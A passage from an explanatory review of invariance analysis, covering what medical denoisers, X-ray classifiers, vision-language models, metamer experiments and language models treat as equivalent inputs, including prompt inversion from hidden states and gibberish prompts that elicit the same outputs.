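which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. For instance, the codes (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The drawback is that this is the autoencoder that failed to capture fine details. A change in a structure that its code doesn't describe would probably not affect the similarity.

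The other way is to train a network h for the purpose. Each training example consists of a scan x, a sample x̃ from its own invariant set and a sample x̃′ from another scan's set. With d for distance, the loss is

max(0, d(h(x), h(x̃)) − d(h(x), h(x̃′)) + α)

The loss is zero once the scan's own sample is closer than the other one by at least the margin α. If the scan's own sample is at a distance of 0.3, the other is at 0.4, and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.1, and training continues to push the two samples apart.

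Training for this second measure assumes that x and x̃ have the same anatomy, which is what the researchers wanted to test. If a sample is missing a vessel, the loss still rewards h for placing it close to the original, so h may learn to ignore some of the changes it is supposed to detect.

Both measures nevertheless sorted the crops sensibly. For each measure, Eulig and colleagues showed four crops per denoiser, ordered from least to most similar. The samples differed from the original in anatomy in the least similar crops and mainly in noise in the most similar ones.

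| Denoiser | Error after denoising | Pixel difference | Autoencoder similarity | Trained similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-10 | 72 | 182 | 0.978 | 0.997 |
| RED-CNN | 66 | 191 | 0.976 | 0.996 |
| WGAN-VGG | 91 | 158 | 0.979 | 0.996 |
| DU-GAN | 80 | 178 | 0.979 | 0.997 |

(The error is the root-mean-square difference from the high-dose image in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1,000 and water 0. Before denoising it was 236. The last three columns compare the samples with the original low-dose scan.)

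Eulig and colleagues conclude that all four denoisers are somewhat invariant to anatomical structures, and that RED-CNN is the most invariant. A hospital can't learn much from this ranking. Autoencoder similarities of 0.976 and 0.979 correspond to angles of 12.6 and 11.8 degrees, and a single denoiser's scores vary from crop to crop by far more than that difference. Most of RED-CNN's differences from the others were statistically significant, but the 1,000 crops came from only five patients, and crops from the same patient are not independent. Some of the gap could also come from the use of separate autoencoders.

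The pixel differences are larger but harder to interpret, because they mix noise with anatomy. RED-CNN has the largest pixel difference and the lowest error, as one would expect of a network that ignores noise well. WGAN-VGG has the smallest difference and the highest error. Its outputs contain more realistic noise textures, so they may well depend more on the noise in the input. This does not mean WGAN-VGG is worse for patients, since Eulig and colleagues warn that such error scores do not correlate well with how human readers rate CT images.

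The broader finding, that denoisers lose some anatomy, is plausible but needs another check. All three measures compare a sample with the original scan, but none tests whether the denoiser gives both the same output. The invertible network's training does not enforce this either. Running the samples with visible anatomical changes back through the denoiser and reporting their fiber loss would show how many of them actually produce the same output as the original scan.

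Even if a denoiser really is invariant to an anatomical structure, it may not be too invariant. At a tenth of the normal dose, some structures disappear into the noise, and no denoiser could recover them reliably. If (0, 30, 0) is as likely to be noise as a vessel, the remedy is a higher dose, not a different network. The samples are evidence against a denoiser only if the low-dose scan contained enough information to show the structure and the denoiser discarded that information.

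Eulig and colleagues make a good case that invariance analysis adds to existing checks. Other methods estimate the uncertainty of a network's output, but that uncertainty can be low even when the network is insensitive to a structure in the input.

### Using one X-ray classifier to check another

An analyst can compare a CT denoiser's output with the original image, but a classifier outputs only scores, so the analyst needs another way to judge which of the differences the classifier ignores matter. Rousselot and colleagues used a second classifier for this.

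They trained two classifiers to recognise five diagnoses in CheXpert X-rays. One was a small network trained on the representations of BiomedClip, a general model for biomedical images and text, which they left unchanged. The other was a ConvNeXt trained end to end. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a condition than to a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Across the five diagnoses, the BiomedClip classifier averaged 0.69 and the ConvNeXt averaged 0.85.

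The cross-check starts from an X-ray that both classifiers label correctly. Guidance produces new X-rays that the BiomedClip classifier gives nearly the same five scores as the original, and the ConvNeXt labels them. For example, the original may show a heart of normal size, while the ConvNeXt labels the heart in a new X-ray as enlarged. Either the heart is enlarged and the BiomedClip classifier missed a difference that matters, or it isn't and the ConvNeXt responded to something irrelevant. Rousselot and colleagues also repeat the procedure with the classifiers' roles reversed.

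The two classifiers often disagreed about the samples, although they agreed much more about the original X-rays. A developer who compared them only on ordinary test images would overestimate how interchangeable they are.

To see which classifier was right, Rousselot and colleagues searched for samples where the original image had no enlarged heart but the other classifier now reported one. In their judgment, the ConvNeXt detected some critical changes that the BiomedClip classifier ignored, while the BiomedClip classifier mostly flagged images in which it was unclear what had changed. That fits the AUROC scores. But they chose these images because the classifiers disagreed, so the images can't show how common either kind of error is.

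Some disagreements may also be trivial, because the classifiers turn probabilities into labels using a threshold. If the threshold is 40%, a rise from 39% to 41% changes the label, even if nothing important changed in the image. Reporting how far the second classifier's probability moved would distinguish these small changes from large ones, such as a jump from 5% to 90%. Flaws in the generated images could also cause disagreements.

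Rousselot and colleagues ran the same test on two ConvNeXts that they had trained identically, and the two mostly agreed about each other's samples. Since these samples came from the same generator as the earlier ones, poor image quality alone is less likely to explain the earlier disagreements. The researchers conclude that identically trained models of the same design tend to have the same invariant sets.

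If so, agreement between such models is weak evidence that their invariances are safe. Two copies of the house model would accept every sample from each other's invariant sets, even those in which a wheelchair user had lost the ground-floor bedroom. Two X-ray networks with the same training data and design could likewise both ignore a faint line at the edge of a lung, and the cross-check would show perfect agreement. A hospital using this method would need a second classifier of a different kind, ideally trained on different data, and even then the cross-check would miss any blind spot the two shared.

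### Rare anatomy and vision-language models

Any check that relies on other models will miss errors that most models make. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, by Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), describes a large group of such errors in vision-language models, which answer written questions about images.

The paper's benchmark has 200 medical images, half with typical anatomy and half with rare variants. The variants include extra fingers and horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused. Another variant, situs inversus, affects about 1 person in 10,000 and mirrors the usual layout of the organs, so the heart points to the right. The 34 questions are simple, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. The correct answer for every rare image differs from the usual one, so a model that gave the textbook answer regardless of the image would get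 all the rare cases wrong.

Across 25 models, accuracy averaged 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. Three medical students averaged 91% and 83% on the same questions. Many of the models' wrong answers described typical anatomy. For patients with fused kidneys, the models reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time.

| Model | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy | Textbook answer given for rare anatomy |
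|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 78.0% | 25.9% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 71.0% | 25.0% | 62.1% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Within the Qwen family, though, the largest model was hardly any better on rare anatomy than the smallest, despite having over a hundred times as many parameters. Letting three of the models reason longer changed their accuracy on rare anatomy by at most four percentage points. Warning the models that the image might show unusual anatomy raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points in seven of the eight models tested and lowered it by 6 in the other.

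Mayer and colleagues couldn't establish which part of a model was at fault. They told three models that the image probably showed rare anatomy and suggested a particular answer. For rare images the suggestion was correct, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95%. For typical images it was wrong, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80% to 42%. The text of a question can evidently influence the answer more than the image does. But the experiment does not show what the vision encoder had recorded, because without the suggestion a model could have got the typical images right by giving the textbook answer and ignoring the image.

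Mayer and colleagues also examined the encoder of Qwen3-VL 8B directly. It produces a list of numbers for each small patch of an image, and they averaged these lists to get one representation per image. For nine of the ten most frequent questions, the smallest distance between a typical and a rare image was below the median distance between two typical images. This is weak evidence that the encoder barely distinguishes rare anatomy, because the comparison is lopsided. For the question about the heart, it compares the smallest of 16 typical-to-rare distances with the median of 6 distances between typical images, and the smallest of 16 will often be lower even if the two groups differ. Averaging the patches can also discard the position of an organ, which is what the question asks about. They acknowledge that the analysis does not show that the information is missing.

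### Does the encoder lose the side of the heart?

Invariance analysis seems well suited to this problem, because it can examine the encoder without involving the language model.

Rousselot and colleagues took an X-ray of a patient with situs inversus from Mayer and colleagues' benchmark and computed its representation with the vision encoder of the model they call Qwen-2B, presumably the smallest Qwen in the table. They then used guidance to generate X-rays with nearly the same representation. The heart is on the left in the samples they show. They infer that the encoder records the heart's position weakly or not at all, and suggest that this helps explain why changing the prompt did not solve the problem.

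The paper refers to situs inversus "cases", but its published evidence consists of selected samples from one X-ray, and it doesn't report how many samples were left out. Mayer and colleagues' benchmark has only four rare images for the question about the heart, so a larger test would have needed more patients. The link to prompting is also indirect, because the Qwen model in Mayer and colleagues' prompting experiment was the 235B version.

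The samples matched their target about as well as samples for ordinary X-rays did, with fiber losses of around 5.5. But the match was loose, since a typical sample was still more than half as far from its target as the nearest other X-ray in the dataset was. The representation may therefore still record which side the heart is on.

The rarity of the condition makes the result harder still to interpret. When matches are only approximate, the odds that a sample should show the heart on the right are

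P(right | h) / P(left | h) = P(right) / P(left) × p(h | right) / p(h | left)

The first factor on the right-hand side is how common the condition is, about 1 to 10,000. The second is how strongly the representation indicates it. Suppose the encoder records the heart's position, and representations close to h are 100 times as common among patients whose heart is on the right. The odds are then still 1 to 100, and a correct sampler would show the heart on the left about 99% of the time. A generator trained on few or no cases of situs inversus would show the heart on the left even more often. The samples therefore can't show whether the encoder discards the heart's position or records it too weakly to outweigh the condition's rarity.

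A much simpler experiment could show whether the encoder or the generator is at fault. Situs inversus is a mirror image of normal anatomy, so flipping an ordinary X-ray and removing any letters that mark the sides gives a good imitation of it. An analyst could run a few hundred X-rays and their mirror images through the encoder and measure how far each representation moves. If the squared distance is usually well below 5.5, the encoder hardly distinguishes the two, and the fault suggested by the samples is real. If it is much larger, the encoder does record the flip, and the generator is more likely at fault. The analyst could also train a small classifier to tell flipped from unflipped X-rays using only the encoder's output. Training the diffusion model on a mixture of both would stop it from favouring hearts on the left.

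### What clinicians have and have not judged

Whether a difference that a model ignores matters to a patient is a medical question, but neither Eulig and colleagues nor Rousselot and colleagues report that a radiologist judged any of their samples. The researchers in the CT study marked the anatomical changes with arrows themselves, and those in the X-ray study decided themselves which changes to the heart were critical. Clinicians helped write the questions for Mayer and colleagues' benchmark, and the medical students answered them, but those images were real scans, not samples from an invariant set.

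A reading study would be fairly easy to design. Radiologists could diagnose originals and samples in random order, without knowing which was which. If they diagnosed an enlarged heart in a sample but not in its original, and the classifier's scores had stayed the same, that would be direct evidence of excessive invariance. They could also say which images looked unnatural, which would help separate the classifier's faults from the generator's. For CT, they would need to see the low-dose scans as well as the denoised ones, to judge whether a missing structure had been visible before denoising.

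None of these papers describes a hospital or regulator that used an invariance analysis to approve, reject or change a medical system. Eulig and colleagues present their work as a step towards clinical use. Mayer and colleagues argue that regulators should require tests on rare but clinically important cases, which would mean collecting more real images of unusual patients. These images would also improve the prior that invariance analysis samples from and provide real examples for checking its findings.

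## Do people treat the same inputs as identical?

Almost anyone can judge the invariances of a model that handles everyday photographs or ordinary speech, though judging those of a medical model requires a radiologist. People wrote the labels that most classifiers learned from, and they can recognise a dog in almost any light and a word in almost any voice. If a person sees a dog in one picture and television static in another, a dog classifier should not give both pictures the same representation.

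Human judgement is a poor standard where a model ought to notice more than people do. Human colour vision relies on three types of sensor, so two physically different mixtures of light can look the same. An instrument that checks the pigments in a batch of paint should distinguish such mixtures, but a test against human judgement would count this as a fault. The same test would penalise a network for finding tumours too faint for a radiologist to see, even if it was built to find them.

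In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot distinguish. Feather and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. Their model metamers differ from a reference image or sound but produce nearly the same numbers at a chosen stage of a network, so they belong, at least approximately, to the reference's invariant set. The researchers then asked people what they saw or heard.

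### Making a metamer

Feather and colleagues used Mahendran and Vedaldi's gradient descent without the regulariser. They recorded the activations A that a photograph or a two-second clip of speech produced at one stage of the network. They then started from white noise, which is not biased towards any object or word, and adjusted it for 24,000 steps, halving the maximum step size every 3,000. Each step reduced the mismatch ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A′ is the activations of the adjusted noise. They discarded any result that failed the two acceptance conditions described earlier.

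In the house model, a candidate with the representation (3, 5.5) has a mismatch of 0.5 / √34, or about 8.6%, from the target (3, 5).

The ReLU can stall the search because it outputs 0 for every negative number. Suppose a unit receives −7 from the noise and outputs 0, while the target output is 2. Raising −7 to −6.9 still gives 0, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate how to change the noise. Feather and colleagues solved this by computing the gradient at the matched layer as if negative numbers passed through unchanged.

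Because a good match at one stage carries over to every later one, the network recognises its own metamers almost by construction.

### What people recognised

For the vision experiments, Feather and colleagues used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and chair. Online participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen its original. Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time, while people in an earlier laboratory version named about 89% of natural photographs correctly. The analysis covered 270 people across 12 image experiments.

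In the six speech experiments, 120 people in total listened to clips and typed the word in the middle of each, choosing from 793 possibilities. Guessing would be correct 0.13% of the time, while participants in the laboratory were correct about 86% of the time for natural speech.

The first experiment tested five standard vision networks, three of which ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark of how well networks predict brain responses. Metamers from the early stages of most networks looked very similar to the originals, and people recognised them. People recognised fewer metamers as the matched stage got deeper, and were close to guessing by the final stage. Many late metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them showed no reliable pattern. The networks recognised the metamers as accurately as they recognised the photographs. Recognition declined in the same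 way for two speech networks, whose late metamers sounded like noise.

Feather and colleagues then varied the training and design of the networks to look for a cause.

| Networks | People per experiment | Recognition of late metamers |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision networks, standard training | 22 | Close to guessing |
| Five vision networks, larger training sets | 21 | Close to guessing |
| Four self-supervised vision networks | 21 or 23 | Close to guessing |
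| Two vision networks trained on restyled photographs | 21 | No better than with standard training |
| Two vision designs, adversarial training | 20 | Much better, but incomplete |
| Two speech networks, standard training | 20 | Very low |
| Two speech networks, adversarial training | 20 | Usually better, but incomplete |

Training with labels does not explain why the metamers are hard for people to recognise, because self-supervised networks had the same problem, although metamers from the intermediate stages of some of them were easier to recognise. Texture bias does not explain it either, because training on photographs with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, left their metamers just as hard to recognise.

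### What adversarial training changes

Feather and colleagues had no strong reason to expect adversarial training to help. Training a network on images altered to fool it teaches it to ignore changes that people ignore, but doesn't directly teach it to notice the changes that people notice.

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in every vision network on which Feather and colleagues tested it. Training with alterations of the same size in random directions did not produce the same benefit, so it matters that the alterations target the network's weaknesses. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search for an ordinary network's metamers also made them easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did.

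For speech, the researchers applied the alterations either to the sound wave or to the cochleagram, a picture of the energy at each frequency over time that imitates the output of the inner ear. Altering the sound wave improved recognition in four of five comparisons. Altering the cochleagram worked better, but many late metamers remained unrecognisable.

Something about adversarial training makes a network's invariances more humanlike, but a developer can't assume that the most robust network has the most humanlike invariances. Across 26 vision networks, those more resistant to attack tended to have more recognisable final-stage metamers, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

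A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet supports the same point. One had a first layer modelled on the visual cortex, and the other, LowpassAlexNet, blurred its signals before subsampling them. They were about equally hard to fool, yet people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often. Blurring may help because it preserves differences that subsampling alone would remove. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between white and black (1, 0, 1, 0) and a layer keeps every second value. The result is (1, 1), the same as for a solid white row. If the layer averages each pair of neighbours before subsampling, the stripes give 0.5 and the white row gives 1, so the two remain distinct. However, most of the improvement was at the middle stages, and the final-stage metamers hardly benefited.

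### Do other networks recognise the metamers?

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to all the others. Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of vision networks and 144 of speech networks, other networks' recognition rates for each stage's metamers closely tracked people's.

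This suggests that much of the mismatch with people comes from quirks of individual networks. If classifying dogs well required every network to classify certain kinds of static as a dog, networks would recognise one another's static. The researchers infer that adversarial training removes some of these quirks, because adding new invariances peculiar to the trained network would have made its metamers harder for other networks to recognise.

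Because of this correlation, a developer could also screen a new network by showing its metamers to a couple of dozen other networks and reserving human testing for doubtful cases. As with the X-ray classifiers, though, the other networks need to differ from the one being tested.

### What recognition measures

The classical test for a metamer is whether an observer can tell two stimuli apart. Feather and colleagues chose a more lenient test because people notice many things that an object classifier should ignore. If a metamer of a dog had a different background, people would see the difference, and a good classifier would fail the classical test.

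Because the test is lenient, a network can pass it while ignoring things that matter. A metamer that changed the dog's breed and removed its collar would still count as a dog. People can also beat chance on badly distorted pictures when they have only 16 options. A network that copied its input would pass perfectly, because its only metamer is the original, but it would be useless as a classifier. High recognisability is therefore weak evidence that a network works as people do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites studies in which adversarially trained networks still differed from people in their error patterns.

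A low score is more informative, but the search does not sample the invariant set evenly, and its path may make quirks easier to find in one network than in another. Small differences between networks' scores therefore mean less than the drop from near-perfect recognition to chance level.

People may achieve invariance without discarding information. A person can recognise a chair from any side and also say which side is showing. Feather and colleagues suggest that brains might keep identity and pose in separate directions of one representation, so that a later step can read either. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* offers some support. It compared many networks and found that those which separated the properties of a scene generally predicted neural responses better, while those with very high invariance to an object's pose predicted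 them noticeably worse. If brains work this way, an ideal network's late layers would discard less and so have fewer metamers.

### Matching several networks at once

If unrecognisable metamers come from the quirks of single networks, a metamer that satisfies several networks should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by taking ten optimisation steps with one network, ten with the next, and so on in rotation, for 40,000 steps. (The metamer procedure has also spread beyond images and sound, as in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025).)

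They compared groups of three or four networks at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. Some groups contained convolutional networks and others vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. For each kind, one group was trained normally and another was trained for robustness. They evaluated the results with around 25 other networks.

Ordinary and robust convolutional groups produced late metamers that other networks often recognised. Lukas and colleagues report average accuracies of 48% for early metamers, 55% for middle ones and 42% for late ones, whereas late metamers in most of their previous experiments had scored below 20%. The judges' accuracies had a spread of more than 20 percentage points at each depth. Metamers from ordinary transformers did not look natural or transfer well. Robust transformers produced clear, natural-looking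 pictures, but other networks often failed to recognise them.

That last result is a reason to be careful about using networks as judges. Lukas and colleagues describe the convolutional metamers as closer to human vision, but they didn't test whether people could recognize them. If a picture looks natural to the researchers but other networks misclassify it, the problem may be with those networks.

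Combining networks should also help for a less interesting reason. An ensemble metamer has to be in the invariant set of every network, and this overlap is smaller than any of the individual sets. If one house model outputs the total number of bedrooms and the distance to the station, and another outputs the number of upstairs bedrooms and the distance, many houses match the outputs of either model, but only (1, 2, 5) matches both. Four networks likewise constrain an image much more than one does, which would bring the metamer closer to the original even if the networks shared no humanlike invariances. Matching a single network at several layers, with a similar number of constraints, would help separate the two explanations.

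Ensemble metamers do not show that any individual network is free of faults either. The static that one network classifies as a dog is still in that network's invariant set, even if it is outside the other networks' sets.

### Letting people steer the search

All these experiments start with the network's invariances and test whether people share them. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) starts with people instead, changing a photograph until a person notices. The method, multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration, first appeared in a preprint, *MAME* (2025).

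A network is still needed to decide which changes to try. Kamao and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and summarised three of its layers with Gram matrices:

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

Here F_ik is the response of filter i at position k. The sum is large if filters i and j respond strongly in the same places, wherever those places are. A Gram matrix therefore describes the textures in an image but not their positions. The researchers extracted the main independent directions in which these matrices vary across 1,000 photographs, and kept three for each layer.

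Eight people took part. In each trial, a participant looked at a central point while three pictures appeared off to one side for 200 milliseconds each. The first two were the original and an altered version, in random order. The third repeated one of them, and the participant had to say which. The software made the alteration smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake, generating new pictures during the experiment. This procedure converges on the size of change that a person detects 70.7% of the time. Each person did 25 trials in each of 54 conditions, which combined three layers, three directions, two signs and three viewing positions.

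The table gives the average threshold in standard deviations of natural variation. The columns show how far from the centre of gaze the picture appeared, in degrees of visual angle.

| Layer | 4° | 8° | 12° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| Middle | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Late | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.191 |

The gap between the early layer and the others is so large partly because the chosen directions account for different shares of the variation in each layer. Kamao and colleagues therefore compared the pictures at threshold with their originals using four measures of image difference, including pixel contrast. On all four, people tolerated the largest changes along the early-layer directions. The researchers conclude that the network's early processing matches human vision less well than its later processing does.

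This is compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that people recognise metamers from early layers but not from late ones, because the two experiments measure opposite failures. Feather and colleagues looked for changes that people notice but that don't affect the network's representation, and few changes leave an early layer's representation unaffected. In MAME, any step along a chosen direction immediately changes the representation, so a high threshold means that people overlook a change that affects the network. An early layer's representation can easily change in ways that people overlook, even if it also reflects nearly all the changes they notice.

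It may not be much of a fault, though. The pictures never appeared at the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest, and the network's first filters respond to fine detail, so the lower sharpness of peripheral vision could explain much of the result. The study also covers only one network and only the texture information in its layers.

People can also judge realistic scenes. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 45 people as they looked at a photograph. During a five-second pause, a diffusion model generated a new scene from a blurred copy of the photograph and DINOv2's representation of the spots each person had looked at. The person then saw either the new scene or the original for 200 milliseconds and said whether it was the same as the first.

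People judged 29.4% of the generated scenes to be the same as the original. Another 12 people judged scenes built from randomly chosen spots, and the rate was 27.7%, not significantly different. In a follow-up with ten people and a different mix of trials, the rate for the full method was 54.5%, so the absolute rate depends a lot on the set-up. The follow-up also found rates of 45.8% for the blurred copy alone and 8.4% for the detailed spots alone, so people evidently rely heavily on the overall layout. Similarity of meaning was the best predictor of a "same" answer, but the selected features together explained only about 4% of the variation.

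The experiment shows that a generator can produce realistic human metamers, so researchers need not rely on asking people to name objects in static. However, Raina and colleagues were studying what people remember of a scene, and did not test whether DINOv2 represents the old and new scenes identically.

### A real defect or an unrealistic input?

Whether unrecognisable metamers matter in practice is disputed. The case against them is that training fixes a network's behaviour on photographs, but countless networks could behave the same on photographs and differently on static. A camera is also unlikely to produce the static that a particular network classifies as a dog. Feather and colleagues themselves say such differences are unsurprising outside the training data, and note that networks often resemble people in experiments with natural images and sounds.

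Results from the self-supervised network SimCLR are good evidence for this view. The metamers that Feather and colleagues generated from its late layers were mostly unrecognisable. Bordes and colleagues used a diffusion model to sample images from its backbone's representations, and these hardly differed from the original animal. Both kinds of image can lie close to the same invariant set, but only the diffusion samples resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. Nanda and colleagues and the Stretch-and-Squeeze experiments showed that the choice of regulariser and search method also matters a great deal.

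Networks with more recognisable metamers also did no better on unusual images. Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues compared how well people recognised each network's metamers with the network's accuracy on two benchmarks of distorted or unfamiliar pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes. The correlations were −0.16 and −0.17, neither significant. If the metamers exposed a general weakness, we would expect at least a modest positive correlation.

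The argument against using a natural-image prior is that it can hide the fault being tested for. A diffusion model trained on photographs will produce a plausible dog even if the network would have accepted an image that looks much less like one. Feather and colleagues say that such priors "defeat the purpose of the metamer test", which is to find out what the network itself has learned. They also argue that the mismatch cannot be an unavoidable result of using images outside the training data, because adversarial training and blurring before subsampling both reduce it.

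Starting the search from noise could still bias it. In a study of human peripheral vision, *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026) generated metamers for simple models that average brightness or contrast over regions that grow with distance from the centre of gaze. They measured how large the regions could be, relative to that distance, before people noticed a difference. For the contrast model, starting from noise or from another photograph gave similar limits when people compared a metamer with the original (0.065 and 0.068). When people compared two metamers with each other, the limit was more than twice as high for metamers started from noise (0.252) as for those started from photographs (0.114).

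Noise-started metamers are thus unusually similar to one another, but the starting point hardly affected comparisons between a metamer and the original, which are closer to what Feather and colleagues tested. This support is modest because only one person, an author of the study, did the trials with photograph-started metamers, and the models are far simpler than a deep network.

Rousselot and colleagues' realistic samples for Inception and the X-ray classifiers are stronger evidence that the problem extends beyond static. A second network often labelled these samples differently from the originals. The labels came from a network rather than human judges, but they suggest that networks have their own peculiar invariances among fairly realistic images too.

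An attacker can also put a realistic image in the wrong invariant set. In one known attack, small changes to a photograph of one object make its activations match those of a different object, while people still see the first. A network's vulnerability to this attack did not always correlate with how recognisable its metamers were, so testing one does not replace testing the other.

The weight to give a noise-like metamer therefore depends on who or what chooses the inputs. It is weak evidence of danger for a classifier that only receives X-rays from a hospital's own scanner, and realistic samples would be more informative there. It deserves more attention if strangers can submit any file, or if another program adjusts images or sounds until the network produces a desired output. Feather and colleagues give the example of software that enhances a signal using a model of hearing. Such software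 can drift towards sounds that produce the desired output in the model but mean nothing to a listener.

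## Does invariance analysis work for text and graphs?

Nearly every method described so far relies on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter or a sound slightly louder, to find inputs in an invariant set. Text can't be changed this gradually because a language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token is halfway between "dog" and "tax". Similarity also needs a new definition, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but have different meanings.

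A more basic problem with text is that a language model's exact invariant set for a prompt may contain only the prompt itself.

### Different prompts almost never share a hidden state

Language models are usually transformers, which compute a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. The hidden state of the last token matters most because the model uses it to predict what comes next. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, with probability one,

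s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

Here s and s′ are prompts, r is the last token's hidden state at the final layer, and θ_T is the model's parameters after T training steps. In words, two different prompts never have the same final hidden state, which means the function from prompts to these states is injective.

The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, which predict text one token at a time, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Their initial parameters must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Common activation functions such as GELU qualify, but ReLU doesn't because it has a corner at zero.

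The house model helps show why this is plausible. Suppose it multiplies the numbers of upstairs and downstairs bedrooms by random weights of about 1.03 and 0.98 before adding them. A house with one bedroom upstairs and two downstairs then scores about 2.99, and a house with two upstairs and one downstairs scores about 3.04. Houses with different upstairs or downstairs counts could tie only if the ratio of the weights were exactly a ratio of whole numbers, which has zero probability for weights drawn from a continuous range.

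It matters that bedrooms come in whole numbers. If a house could have 1.517 bedrooms, a whole line of houses would share each score, as before. Similarly, there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the counting argument that guarantees some loss for photographs doesn't apply to them. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that the components of a transformer do merge inputs if the inputs can be arbitrary numbers, so language models are invertible only for a restricted range of inputs.

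Nikolaou and colleagues' proof follows the same logic as the argument about random weights. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a real-analytic function of the model's settings. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They construct settings that separate the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere. They then show that gradient descent almost surely never moves a model into the set where it is zero.

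They also looked for collisions in trained models, counting any distance below 0.000001 between two prompts' last hidden states as a collision. They found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. For two smaller models, they then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and added every token in the vocabulary to each. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision.

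The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. The prompt pairs that were hardest to separate also moved closer together as prompts got longer.

Injectivity allows someone with the hidden states to recover the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm works through the prompt in order, trying possible tokens at each position until one reproduces the hidden state there. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in an average of 28 seconds each. However, it needs the hidden state at every position. The last one alone should be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. *Recovering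 Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also studies recovery from the states at every position, and likewise finds that the difficulty is computing the answer efficiently, not whether a unique answer exists.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a researcher fails to find some information in a hidden state, the information is still there. This is true, but it helps little in finding out what a model ignores. Scores of 2.99 and 3.04 are different, but if the next step rounds both to 3, the difference doesn't help a buyer who needs a ground-floor bedroom. An analyst of a language model therefore needs a looser definition of the invariant set. Two prompts might count as equivalent if they lead to the same output, or if their representations in some part of the model are within a chosen distance of each other.

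### Prompts that lead to the same output

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, define similarity by output. They compare an original prompt p* with a candidate p by the KL divergence between the model's possible responses to each:

KL(P(· | p*) ‖ P(· | p))

To make this small, they generate 100 responses to the original prompt and search for another prompt that makes those responses as probable as possible. Ordinary gradient descent would end at values that don't correspond to actual tokens, so they use gradients only to suggest which tokens to swap, then run the model on the suggestions to see which swap works best.

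One original prompt was "Describe the star formation process." When asked to guess the prompt from the responses, GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The search found a string that begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of only 4.4. When the search started from GPT-4's guesses, it improved on them for 92 of 100 prompts.

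By this measure, the model treats gibberish as closer to the original than a sensible English question is. But the match is loose, because a divergence of 4.4, assuming natural logarithms, means that a typical response to the original is about 80 times less probable after the garbled prompt. Some of the English question's larger divergence is reasonable, because it asks for something slightly different. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) instead counts a garbled string as equivalent if models can translate it back into the original text.

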